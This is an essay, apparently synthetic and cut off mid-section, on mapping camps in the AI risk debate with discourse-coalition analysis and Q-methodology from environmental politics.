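# Mapping the discourse coalitions in the AI risk debate with methods from environmental politics

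## What is a discourse coalition, and why look to environmental politics to find one?

In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers, executives, politicians, campaigners and journalists argue publicly about which harms AI systems cause or may cause, how bad those harms are, and who should act on them. Observers usually sort these people into camps such as AI safety, AI ethics and accelerationism. They mostly rely on impressions formed over a few years of following the debate.

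A "camp" can be a group of people who believe the same things, talk about a problem in the same way, belong to the same organisations or want the same policy, and none of these guarantees the others. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were competing to build the systems in question. Two months earlier Bengio had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest systems, but the three executives had not. The four men are in one camp if we group them by language, but not if we group them by employer or policy demand. Much of the quarrelling over who belongs where is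 about which criterion to use.

Political scientists who study the environment met this difficulty decades ago and developed a vocabulary for it. They also built methods on that vocabulary, chiefly Q-methodology, which compares people by their full rankings of the same statements, and discourse network analysis, which records who agrees with which claims in public texts.

### Discourse, storyline, coalition

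Much of the vocabulary comes from the Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer, who compared the acid rain controversies in Britain and the Netherlands in *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (1995). He defined a discourse as "an ensemble of notions, ideas, concepts and categorizations" through which people give meaning to social and physical things, and which they sustain through identifiable practices. People sustain a way of thinking about pollution through the forms inspectors fill in and the figures ministries collect, as well as through speeches. *A decade of discourse analysis of environmental politics achievements, challenges, perspectives* (2005) distinguishes a discourse from a discussion, defining a discourse as a regularity in language that an analyst can find within conversations. Two people can therefore draw on different discourses in the same discussion.

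A storyline is a short account of a problem that lets people with different knowledge and motives speak about it in the same way. Hardly anyone in an environmental dispute understands all of it. An atmospheric chemist knows how sulphur dioxide turns into acid in a cloud, a fish biologist knows what acid water does to trout, and the minister who has to decide may know neither. The storyline "Power stations burn coal, the wind carries the acid, the lakes die" lets all three discuss the problem with one another. It also moves the argument towards what Hajer called closure, when people treat the problem as defined and turn to solutions.

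A discourse coalition is a set of actors who use the same storylines over some period, within an identifiable set of practices. Hajer's 1993 definition, quoted in Powerbase's *Discourse coalition*, is broader and counts the storylines and practices as parts of the coalition along with the people. The members need not like each other. Rydin (1999) points out in *Can We Talk Ourselves into Sustainability?* that a coalition can even include people who are unaware of each other's existence, because common assumptions and concepts connect them.

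A weakness of Hajer's approach is that a researcher has to assemble each storyline from what people said. *Impending doom or unnecessary panic?*, which applies the approach to polluted mine water near Johannesburg, criticizes him for leaving no clear instructions for doing this. Without such instructions, an analyst who "identifies" two storylines may be doing much the same thing, with better terminology, as the observer who writes down the camps they think they have seen.

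### Acid rain in Britain

Acid rain became a public issue in October 1967, when the scientist Svante Odén published an alarming article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, according to IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute. By the 1980s it had become what Hajer (2020), in *Acid Rain*, calls an emblem, a single case through which people understood environmental problems in general. A dispute over sulphur was therefore also a dispute over how governments should make environmental policy.

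The British government kept denying that sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from the country's coal-fired power stations damaged the environment abroad, and Britain became known as "the dirty man of Europe". Hajer noted in his 1993 study of the case that most analysts explained this by interests. In their account, powerful actors did not want to pay, so they delayed and used scientific uncertainty as an excuse.

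Hajer looked instead at the words and routines that made delay seem reasonable. He described two coalitions. One, which he called traditional-pragmatist, shared a storyline that Britain acts on sound science, case by case and at reasonable cost, and that the science was not yet conclusive. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned power company, used this storyline, as did ministers and officials. They did not have to want the same thing to use it. It could serve a company facing a large bill, an inspector proud of negotiating plant by plant, or a scientist who thought the evidence was weak.

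An eco-modernist coalition opposed them. It included environmental groups, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution (a standing advisory body) and members of parliament. Its storyline came from ecological modernisation, the idea that preventing pollution pays and that ordinary politics can solve the environmental crisis. Its members' agreement was shallow too. A campaigner who distrusted industrial growth and a member of parliament who wanted more of it could both say that prevention was cheaper than cure.

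Hajer's account adds most to the story about interests through its attention to practices. Times Higher Education's *Catastrophe as a matter of choice* (1996), Anna Bramwell's review of his book, summarises his findings that the government left policy to state bodies that dragged their feet over pollution statistics, that the country had no consistent monitoring, and that no actor in the process was concerned with the health of trees. A storyline that demands proof is very hard to challenge in a country that does not collect the evidence. This did not require a conspiracy, and Rydin observes of storylines generally that groups do not have to keep pressing claims the prevailing story already accepts.

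Hajer used a two-step test for the influence of a discourse. The first step, discourse structuration, happens when a discourse starts to dominate how a policy field, a firm or a society thinks about an issue. The second, discourse institutionalisation, happens when that discourse then hardens into institutional arrangements. In Britain the newer, eco-modernist storyline passed the first step but largely failed the second. Ministers took up its language, but when the government agreed in 1986 to fit sulphur-removing equipment at a few large coal-fired stations, it justified the decision in the old terms, by citing new scientific evidence. The Dutch went further and adopted critical loads, an approach that calculates policy targets from how much acid trees and soils can bear.

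This explains how a position held together and why it lasted, which the existence of an interest alone does not. It does not show that interests were unimportant, and the electricity board plainly had some. Bramwell raised a sharper objection, that Hajer treats the ranking of environmental problems as a social construct but the ill health of trees as a plain fact, and does not really say whether the Dutch policy had begun to work. Her objection applies to any debate about risk, because we can know who shares a storyline without knowing whether it is true.

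### Dryzek's four questions

The political theorist John Dryzek produced the best-known classification of environmental discourses. His idea of a discourse is close to Hajer's. In *Exploring the Accents of Discourse*, Love (2024) quotes the definition that Dryzek and Jeffrey Berejikian used in 1993, in which a discourse is "a shared set of capabilities" for putting words together into texts that others can understand. Those capabilities come with assumptions and judgements.

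In *The Politics of the Earth* (1997), Dryzek analysed each discourse by asking which entities it recognises as existing, which relationships it assumes to be natural (such as competition or hierarchy), who the agents are and what motivates them, and which metaphors and other rhetorical devices its users rely on. Two opposed discourses, survivalism and the Promethean discourse, show how these questions work. Survivalism, prominent in the 1970s, is the discourse of limits to growth. Dryzek named the Promethean discourse after the Titan who stole fire for humanity.

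| Dryzek's question | Survivalism | Promethean discourse |
|---|---|---|
| Entities recognised | Finite resources, the carrying capacity of ecosystems, populations, elites | Markets, prices, technology, people; nature only as raw matter |
| Relationships assumed natural | Conflict, hierarchy and control | Human dominance over nature, competition |
| Agents and motives | Elites, whose motives are open to change | Everyone, out of material self-interest |
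| Key metaphors | Overshoot and collapse, the commons, Spaceship Earth | Machines, rising trend lines |

The two sides could have argued for ever about whether copper would run out, since in one discourse copper is a stock and in the other it is whatever human ingenuity makes of it. (Roughly speaking, they did.)

Dryzek sorted the rest by how they depart from industrial society as it stands. The departure can be reformist or radical, and it can be prosaic, taking the existing political and economic order as given, or imaginative, redefining that order. Crossing these two distinctions gives four families: problem solving by experts, voters or markets (reformist and prosaic), survivalism (radical and prosaic), sustainability (reformist and imaginative) and green radicalism (radical and imaginative). The neatness of this scheme calls for some suspicion. Rydin remarked that the sustainable development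 debates contain tens or even hundreds of arguments, while the competing typologies fit them all into three or four categories. Dryzek arrived at his families by reading, and only evidence from people can settle whether their views fit them.

### Shared words and shared beliefs

The main rival to the discourse coalition is the advocacy coalition, a concept that the American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began developing in the late 1980s. An advocacy coalition consists of actors who share policy beliefs and coordinate their action over time. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) trace the advocacy coalition framework to research on belief systems and on how governments implement laws, and to a view of individuals as having limited rationality and filtering information. Researchers use the framework mainly to explain how coalitions form and learn, and why policy changes.

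Leifeld, in *Discourse Network Analysis*, compares advocacy coalitions with discourse coalitions. In the framework of Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith, a policy field usually has between two and five advocacy coalitions. They form around preferences for particular policy instruments across many issues, they tend to last for decades, and learning takes place within them more than between them. Discourse coalitions in Hajer's sense form around the arguments for or against one issue at a time. Leifeld points out that a researcher who records justifications for and against a single proposal will therefore tend to find two opposed coalitions, by design, while one who records support for many different instruments may find more. The number of coalitions a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the definition they started with.

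People sometimes share words without sharing beliefs. *The Politics of Environmental Networks* (Ocelík, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2025) includes a study of how farm producers and environmental groups together stalled a trade agreement between the European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur, through what the editors call opportunistic framing. Political scientists call this a "Baptist-Bootlegger" coalition, after the preachers and illegal distillers who both gained from bans on selling alcohol. Research on Swiss climate policy in the same collection found that similar beliefs and coordination reinforce each other over time. So an alliance of convenience might not remain one, though data from a single point in time cannot show how it is changing.

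In the AI debate, a shared statement is therefore evidence only of a discourse coalition. To call the signatories of the May 2023 statement an advocacy coalition, we would need evidence that they share policy beliefs and coordinate.

### The main labels in the AI debate

*AI safety* usually refers to a research community concerned that capable AI systems could fail or that people could lose control of them, in the worst case permanently. Its members work to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to test them for dangerous abilities and to keep people able to correct them. Many work at the companies that build the systems.

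The *AI ethics* community focuses on injustice and harm from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. A founding piece of evidence is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that classify faces by gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The agents in this discourse are mostly companies and public authorities, seldom the AI systems themselves.

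*Accelerationism* is the view that faster AI development is good for humanity and that restraint is the greater danger. Its supporters began spreading the label "effective accelerationism" online in 2022, and in 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto expressing similar views. Accelerationism fits Dryzek's Promethean column fairly well.

The view of *AI as a normal technology* comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, with its effects taking decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. They would rather make society more resilient than take drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence.

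These four differ in kind. AI safety and AI ethics are communities with conferences and funders, accelerationism is a political attitude, and the fourth is a thesis that two authors named. Listing them together mixes the criteria of belief, language and organisation.

### How far the comparison with the environment holds

Ocelík and colleagues attribute the complexity of environmental problems to the variety of actors, high uncertainty and conflict, and effects that accumulate and cross both borders and economic sectors. They add that dealing with such problems means redistributing costs and benefits among people whose interests and values differ. Almost all of this description also applies to AI. The AI debate involves large interests, with AI developers in the place of the coal and electricity industries, and long time horizons, since much of the argument concerns systems that nobody has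 built yet.

Perhaps the closest parallel between environmental politics and the AI risk debate is that expertise is contested in both. Hajer argued, in Bramwell's summary, that the environmental debates of the 1990s relied on computer projections and complex extrapolations, which shut out laypeople and favoured scientists who lobbied. Forecasts of AI progress and its dangers have the same effect. In both fields, it is also hard to separate experts from interested parties. In 1983 the British electricity and coal boards paid for a five-million-pound research programme on acidified waters, which the Royal Society ran with its Norwegian and Swedish counterparts. Much of today's research on AI risk comes from AI companies.

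The comparison is weaker on measurement. People arguing about acid rain could eventually measure the acidity of a lake and the tonnes of sulphur leaving a chimney. IVL credits large scientific efforts and science-based international agreements with the substantial fall in emissions that followed. Since 1988, climate policy has had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. AI has many tests of what systems can do but no agreed unit for how dangerous they are. The United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on AI only in August 2025, so that panel lacks the climate panel's decades of settled procedure. A trusted assessment lets an analyst at least try to separate people who reject the evidence from people who accept it but weigh it differently, which is much harder to do in the AI debate.

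The subject of debate also changes faster in AI than in climate politics. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in its 2013 report. A researcher could ask people whether they agreed with a statement about warming in 1990 and again in 2010, and the question would be roughly the same. A statement about what AI systems cannot do may become false before the study that uses it is published. If someone's answer to it changes after two years, they may have moved to a different discourse, or they may only have noticed that the systems improved.

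## Which camps do existing typologies of the AI risk debate describe, and on what evidence?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, knew of no attempt to map the whole range of views on AI, but many partial maps exist. Some have two camps, others have three or six, and one 2026 study uses none. The numbers differ largely because the researchers asked different questions, such as when a harm will arrive, whether AI will transform society, or what a government should do about AI. Their evidence ranges from an author's own reading to about ten thousand public comments. More evidence does not always mean better-founded camps, because some researchers fixed the camps before looking at any evidence.

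### Near-term and long-term risk

In the late 2010s, researchers often divided AI risks by time. Near-term risks came from systems already in use, such as discrimination by hiring software. Long-term risks came from systems that did not exist yet, and went as far as human extinction. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked the two sides to work together. A year later, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the distinction conflates four things: how advanced a system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. These can vary independently, since a person may expect an extreme harm soon, or a mild one that lasts for a century. Bristow and colleagues add that both labels are probably inaccurate about timing, because bias will persist for the foreseeable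 future and failures of control may do serious harm within a decade.

The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023 made the distinction a point of open dispute. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected some of the replies. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality, the decay of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that a focus on existential threats implies that other harms "are not happening or are not of consequence". The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". The three objected on different grounds, although they sound like one camp. Calo disputed which harms are real, Riedl worried that other harms would get less attention, and Bryson questioned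 the signatories' motives.

Sætra and Danaher call the split into two camps "arbitrary and unnecessary", partly because some people are assessing how likely and how bad a risk is, while others are objecting to the political effects of talking about it. They propose borrowing a method from corporate risk management, in which an organisation scores each risk by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. In their tentative chart, extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while discrimination has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. They see no reason why a society could not prepare for both, much as a chemical company can prepare for a spill and for the end of its carbon-heavy business model at the same time.

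The risk matrix sorts risks instead of people, which is an improvement. But the two sides disagree about the likelihood score itself, and anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years will not accept a score of "low". Sætra and Danaher also concede that some critics are unlikely to join a discussion based on a risk matrix, among them Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the concern with extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Their evidence for the camps consists of a few public posts and press quotations, which show that some people quarrelled but not how everyone else is divided.

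Typologies still use the division by time, under other names. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) separates observable "Level 1" risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, from speculative "Level 2" risks, such as a misaligned superintelligence. This sorts the risks much as before, but calling the second group speculative also passes judgment on it, and few people who work on misalignment would describe their own subject that way.

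### Ethics, Alignment and everyone else

Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype in order to challenge it. They capitalize Ethics and Alignment to mark them as caricatures. In the caricature, Ethics cares about social harms, sees their causes as social, dismisses the excitement about recent AI as hype and holds developers responsible for what they build. Alignment cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical, thinks the excitement is justified and regards the future as partly determined by geopolitics and competition. Alignment is also motivated by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, which Ethics rejects.

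They do find real differences, mainly over probability. People near the Alignment end think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents nobody can control, while people near the Ethics end think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Much of the argument about urgency, funding and good faith follows from this disagreement. The two groups also differ in values. Alignment researchers tend to count the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while Ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

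Bristow and colleagues argue that there are more than two camps because many questions cut across the Ethics–Alignment divide. They list nine, including whether openly released models will pose a significant risk, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 combinations of answers, and there would be two camps only if nearly everyone held one of two combinations, or something close to it. They accept that the answers may correlate with the divide, but we cannot tell how strongly by reading.

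They relied on their reading and on comments from people in both groups and in neither. They withheld the names of those people and part of the reference list because the topic was so sensitive, so outsiders cannot check some of the evidence. Their list of further groups includes effective accelerationists, AI security professionals, the open-source community, regulators and the "majority world". The list is useful because it goes beyond two camps, but like the usual four labels it sorts people by several different criteria, and one person could belong to several of these groups.

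### Sorting people by what they expect

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into transformationalists and skeptics, each with a strong and a weak variety. The division depends on whether someone thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society. It sets aside whether AI will help or harm.

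| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is inevitable (the inventor Ray Kurzweil, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman) | Transformation is likely but not guaranteed (the philosopher Nick Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Long-range prediction is possible, but transformationalists use the wrong model (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

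They argue that these people disagree less about the technology than about its history. The clearest example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis, whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then levels off, but he thinks each new technology starts a steeper curve, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks the whole process is an S-curve too. Such a curve is usually written as *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the growth rate and *t*₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is almost identical to *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), which is exponential growth. Data from the early part of the curve therefore fit both theories, and the two men differ in where in history they believe we are.

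S-curves are not a law of nature either. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans are now online. This counts a little against Fisher and Severini, who describe the dispute over AGI as philosophical and subjective, because Modis's belief about history led to a numerical forecast that turned out to be wrong. Evidence can settle some of these disagreements, though often too late to be useful for policy.

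Fisher and Severini built their camps by tracing ideas through books and papers. They describe the skeptics as more a collective reaction to other people's arguments than an organised camp, so half of their typology is a residual category.

Narayanan and Kapoor have contrasted their view of AI as a normal technology with different positions in two publications. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrasted it with both utopian and dystopian views, because both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon reaches superintelligence.

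In the newer typology, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place people on two axes, how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as the pace at which organisations change. They call people who take only the potential seriously technological determinists, and say that many chief executives of AI companies talk this way. At the other extreme they see a defence of the status quo. They place themselves in the quadrant that takes both seriously, and want to reform institutions.

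The second axis separates the claim that AI will be very powerful from the claim that it will change everything quickly, which people easily confuse. But two axes produce four quadrants whether or not anyone holds the views in each one. The essay also announces the authors' new research organisation, STABL, and uses the chart to explain its purpose. The chart is a clear statement of position, but it does not show how many people hold each view.

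### Reading camps out of texts

Some researchers have tried to base their camps on documents. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from the science-studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff for shared visions of a desirable future that science and technology can bring about. Their groups are proponents of existential risk, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, and they read one text for each:

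- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence
- Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023)
- the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded

They compare the texts on the future each describes, the social order it favours, the role it gives science and how much choice it says people have. MIRI's aim is survival, Andreessen's is growth, and DAIR's is justice for marginalised communities, including the right not to build a harmful system.

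Their less expected finding is that all three are deterministic. MIRI treats catastrophe as nearly certain without drastic intervention, Andreessen treats free markets as the only road to prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. This may reflect how manifestos are written more than how these groups think about AI. Anybody who writes a call to action is likely to argue that things will go badly if readers do nothing, and a climate campaigner's would also count as deterministic. Bristow and colleagues' stereotype conflicts with the finding, since it has the Ethics side crediting developers with a great deal of power over the outcome. DAIR's text also describes how to do research, including paying participants for their labour, so it is an odd text to compare with one about the end of humanity.

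Oldenburg and Papyshev say they first chose the groups, based on how each assesses risk, and then chose the texts. They call the result a snapshot and leave a full taxonomy to others.

The largest body of evidence comes from the United States government. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and in April it published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, sorted them into six worldviews:

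- Accelerationists, who want speed and little regulation
- Responsible AI Advocates, who want fairness and transparency
- Open AI Innovators, who want open-source models and shared data
- Safety Advocates, who want to prevent catastrophic risks
- Public Interest AI, for people concerned with rights and equity
- National Security Hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset

The six worldviews came from an earlier paper by Carvão and colleagues. The researchers read 45 submissions closely and had a language model assign a primary and a secondary worldview to every submission in the whole set. In a trial, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed on about 85% of the worldviews. The researchers chose Gemini for the full job because it was cheaper, and added rules to the prompt for overlapping labels.

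Agreement between two models shows that they applied the instructions in a similar way, but not that the six categories fit the people who wrote in. The published prompt gives some reason to doubt the fit. It lists "compete with China" as a typical Accelerationist phrase, but another rule assigns comments about a global AI race to the National Security Hawks. The government's request also grew out of an order about American leadership in AI, so anyone hoping to influence the plan had good reason to talk about American leadership. Meta did so to argue for exporting open models, and Anthropic to argue for tighter export controls. In Hajer's terms, this looks like a storyline used by people with different aims, but the Harvard method records it as a worldview.

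Some of the comments sent to the White House hardly fitted any of the six worldviews, none of which is a rejection of AI. The researchers had the model discard 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and one of their examples of such comments begins "AI has no place in the future of America". Another 463 comments were kept but received no valid second label. Most of these expressed deep opposition to AI, often describing generative AI as theft from artists and writers, and some asked for a halt to its development.

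Carvão and colleagues conclude that their typology "proved effective" for categorising the responses, but this test could hardly have failed, because the model had to choose from the list. The close reading is more informative, because the differences it found don't depend on the choice of labels. Companies mostly wanted federal law to override state laws on AI and rarely mentioned discrimination, while civil-society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states.

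### Debates in place of camps

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) began without a list of camps. They gathered 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, all in English and from 2018 or later. A program represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts, and then grouped the words into clusters. One cluster contained "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", and the researchers named it Existential Risk. They used early versions of the clusters as prompts in 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom they interviewed in both 2021 and 2023.

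From this material, Anthis and colleagues identified three debates, each of which they treat as a spectrum. The debate about method runs from systems that experts design rule by rule to abilities that emerge from huge amounts of data and computing power. The debate about mind runs from AI as a tool to AI as a coworker or companion. The debate about morality is chiefly about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. They contrast these debates with the four narratives that Gilardi and colleagues found in the news: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks.

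Safety and ethics are almost indistinguishable here. People who distrust systems that learn from masses of data associate them with both bias today and possible extinction, and both worries count towards slowing down. Individuals are also hard to place. A participant called Raymond mocked the idea of enslaving something smarter than its makers, hoped that AI might pull humanity out of a downward spiral, and wanted systems that could refuse orders because a malicious user might do great damage with an obedient one. He shares some views with accelerationists and others with safety researchers, but probably neither group would consider him a member.

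The program found clusters of words, and the researchers then identified the three debates by interpretation. Only one researcher coded the interviews. A cluster also does not show what a writer thinks, since someone who posts about machines wiping out humanity may be warning about it or mocking the people who do. The interview participants came from LinkedIn events, half of them lived in the United States, and all worked with AI, so the interviews are weak evidence about campaigners or the general public. The results even hint at camps, because participants who talked about morality tended to stress either benefits or risks and seldom mixed them. The study does not compare each person's positions on morality, mind and method, so we cannot tell whether this split goes along with their views on the other two.

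### The same four positions in every typology

Four public positions show how much these typologies differ. Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI models and asks the US government to require safety tests of such models. Andreessen speaks for accelerationism. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies that exist or soon will. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call it untenable to recognise the harms while leaving room for "responsible" use. The fourth position is that AI is a normal technology.

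| Typology | Anthropic | Marc Andreessen | Emily Bender | AI as a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term or long-term risk | Long-term | Neither | Near-term | Neither (its authors write about the medium term) |
| Ethics or Alignment | Alignment | Neither | Ethics | Neither |
| Three imaginaries | Existential risk, but builds the systems | Accelerationist | Critical AI | None |
| Six worldviews | Safety Advocate and National Security Hawk | Accelerationist | Public Interest AI, at a stretch | Unclear |
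| Mind and morality debates | Between slowing down and speeding up | A tool; speed up | A tool; slow down | A tool; unclear on speed |
| Potential and bottlenecks | Potential only | Potential only | Not potential | Both |
| Transformationalists or skeptics | Transformationalist | Transformationalist | Skeptic | In between |

Some of these placements come from the typologies themselves. Carvão and colleagues labelled both Anthropic and Andreessen's investment firm, Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen as their accelerationist, and Bristow and colleagues cited him as someone who fits neither of their stereotypes. The remaining placements follow from the typologies' definitions, and several are open to argument.

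Existing typologies conflict most sharply over where to place Anthropic and Andreessen. Most people would sort them as opponents because they disagree about whether government should restrain AI developers, but sorting them by how much change they expect from AI puts them on the same side. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate technological determinism with a link to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about compressing a century of progress into a few years. Fisher and Severini apply the same kind of grouping on a larger scale, putting Altman, Suleyman and Bostrom in one camp although the three disagree about how dangerous AI is.

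Bender and the normal-technology authors present the opposite case. Both reject the idea of AI as an autonomous being, so they would look like allies in a dispute about superintelligence. But Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI a transformative technology with the potential for broad benefits, while Bender and Muldowney write of "synthetic text extruding machines". The Harvard labels don't fit Bender well. The closest is Public Interest AI, but the prompt defines it as seeking AI systems that advance public welfare, and Bender is not seeking better AI systems.

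Each typology addresses a different question, so none of these placements is exactly wrong. But it would be a mistake to assume that the camps from one typology hold for another question, for example that everyone who fears extinction wants strict regulation, or that everyone who doubts superintelligence opposes AI.

### Assumed and discovered categories

A researcher cannot find out whether human heights fall into distinct groups by measuring a jockey, a postman and a basketball player. The measurements will be accurate and the three heights plainly different, but the researcher chose the three people for being different. Measuring thousands more people would not help if an assistant had to record each one as "jockey", "postman" or "basketball player".

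In both Oldenburg and Papyshev's study of three texts and the Harvard study, the categories are assumed, meaning that the researchers brought them to the evidence. Categories are discovered when they come out of the evidence by a procedure that could have produced different ones. A fair test of any typology is therefore whether the study could have found a different number of camps, or none. Neither of these studies could have, though the Harvard researchers could at least have found that one of their labels was nearly empty. Researchers who sort the debate from their own reading might have ended up with other camps, but nobody else can repeat their judgement to check.

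A typology that fails this test can still clarify an argument. A pure example of each position makes it easier to see what the position depends on, as the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis does for beliefs about exponential growth. But such examples do not show how many people hold a position, or whether those who accept one part of it accept the rest. Some evidence on AI does not start from exemplars. Severin Field found two clusters of experts in a survey, and other studies have examined who publishes with whom in safety and ethics. To show that the camps exist, researchers would have to present the same wide range of statements to people who had not been sorted beforehand, and analyse the responses with a method that does not assume how many groups there are, or that there are any.

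## How does a Q study turn individual rankings into shared viewpoints?

In a Q study, a researcher asks a deliberately varied group of a few dozen people to rank the same set of statements, then looks for people whose whole rankings are similar. The researcher makes several decisions along the way, and some of them can change the result.

### Correlating people instead of questions

The psychologist William Stephenson proposed the method in a 1935 letter to *Nature*. He had been an assistant to Charles Spearman, who developed factor analysis, a technique for reducing a large table of correlations to a few underlying patterns, or factors. Psychologists used it on test results. When they found that people who did well at vocabulary also tended to do well at arithmetic, they inferred that something more general explained both.

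*Q Methodology as the Foundation for a Science of Subjectivity* (Brown, 1994) reprints the letter in which Stephenson reversed this procedure. He took a collection of tests, essays or pictures, had each person scale all of them, and then correlated the people.

In an ordinary opinion survey, an approach Q researchers call R methodology, a pollster might ask 2,000 people whether they fear extinction from AI and whether they want stricter laws, then correlate the two sets of answers. A high correlation means that the two opinions tend to go together. A Q study instead correlates two people's rankings of, say, forty statements, and a high correlation means that they see the issue as a whole in a similar way.

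Some of Stephenson's critics said he had only swapped the rows and columns of a table. Brown replies that the change was conceptual. The older approach, called R, uses tests to measure people, whereas Q has each person measure the statements by deciding how much each one matters to them compared with the rest. Zabala explains in *qmethod*, which introduces a free program for Q analysis, that this also gives all the numbers the same unit. Swapping the rows and columns of a table of ordinary measurements would instead mix centimetres, seconds and exam marks in the same column. Brouwer (1992) compared Q and R analyses and found only limited agreement between their results.

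### From a debate to a pack of cards

A Q study begins with the concourse, the whole range of things people say about an issue. Brown (1993), in *A Primer on Q Methodology*, mentions interviews, newspapers, talk shows and essays as sources, and researchers have also used country music and Gary Larson cartoons. The items have to be matters of opinion, so "2 + 2 = 4" would be useless because it expresses no point of view. A concourse has no natural end, so researchers settle for a large collection, which Love puts at 100 to 300 statements.

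Nobody can sensibly rank 300 statements, so the researcher cuts them down to a Q-set, usually of 30 to 80. To keep the set balanced, many researchers divide the concourse into categories and take the same number of statements from each. Brown describes a two-by-three grid of categories, with eight statements from each of the six cells, for a total of 48.

*The Role of Multistakeholder Platforms in Environmental Governance* (Siangulube, 2023) illustrates the work involved in preparing the statements for a Q study, in this case on forums in Kalomo District, Zambia, where officials, farmers and others negotiate over land. Siangulube gathered 66 statements from workshop proceedings, published literature, interviews and a trial exercise with eight people. He removed redundant statements to leave 45, then tested these on three people and ended with 42. The final set covered land use (12), conflict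 management (15), and governance and funding (15).

These categories only help researchers select statements. They do not determine what a statement means to the person who ranks it. For example, Brown took 20 remarks about Q-methodology from an online discussion, half of them technical and half more philosophical, and sorted them from ten standpoints, his own and nine that he simulated. He found three viewpoints. One favoured the technical statements and another the philosophical ones. The third, that researchers should use Q to test hypotheses, drew on both kinds, so he would have missed it if he had only compared the two categories.

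The researcher's choice of statements still limits what the study can find. For example, if no card in a Q-set mentions the complaint that generative AI steals from artists and writers, no factor can centre on that complaint, however many participants agree with it.

Researchers also choose the participants, called the P-set, deliberately. They look for as many different views as they can, including rare ones, and do not try to match the proportions in the population. Brown writes that even studies of public opinion rarely use more than 50 people. Siangulube looked for people with knowledge and experience of dealing with natural-resource problems through the forums.

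### Sorting on a forced grid

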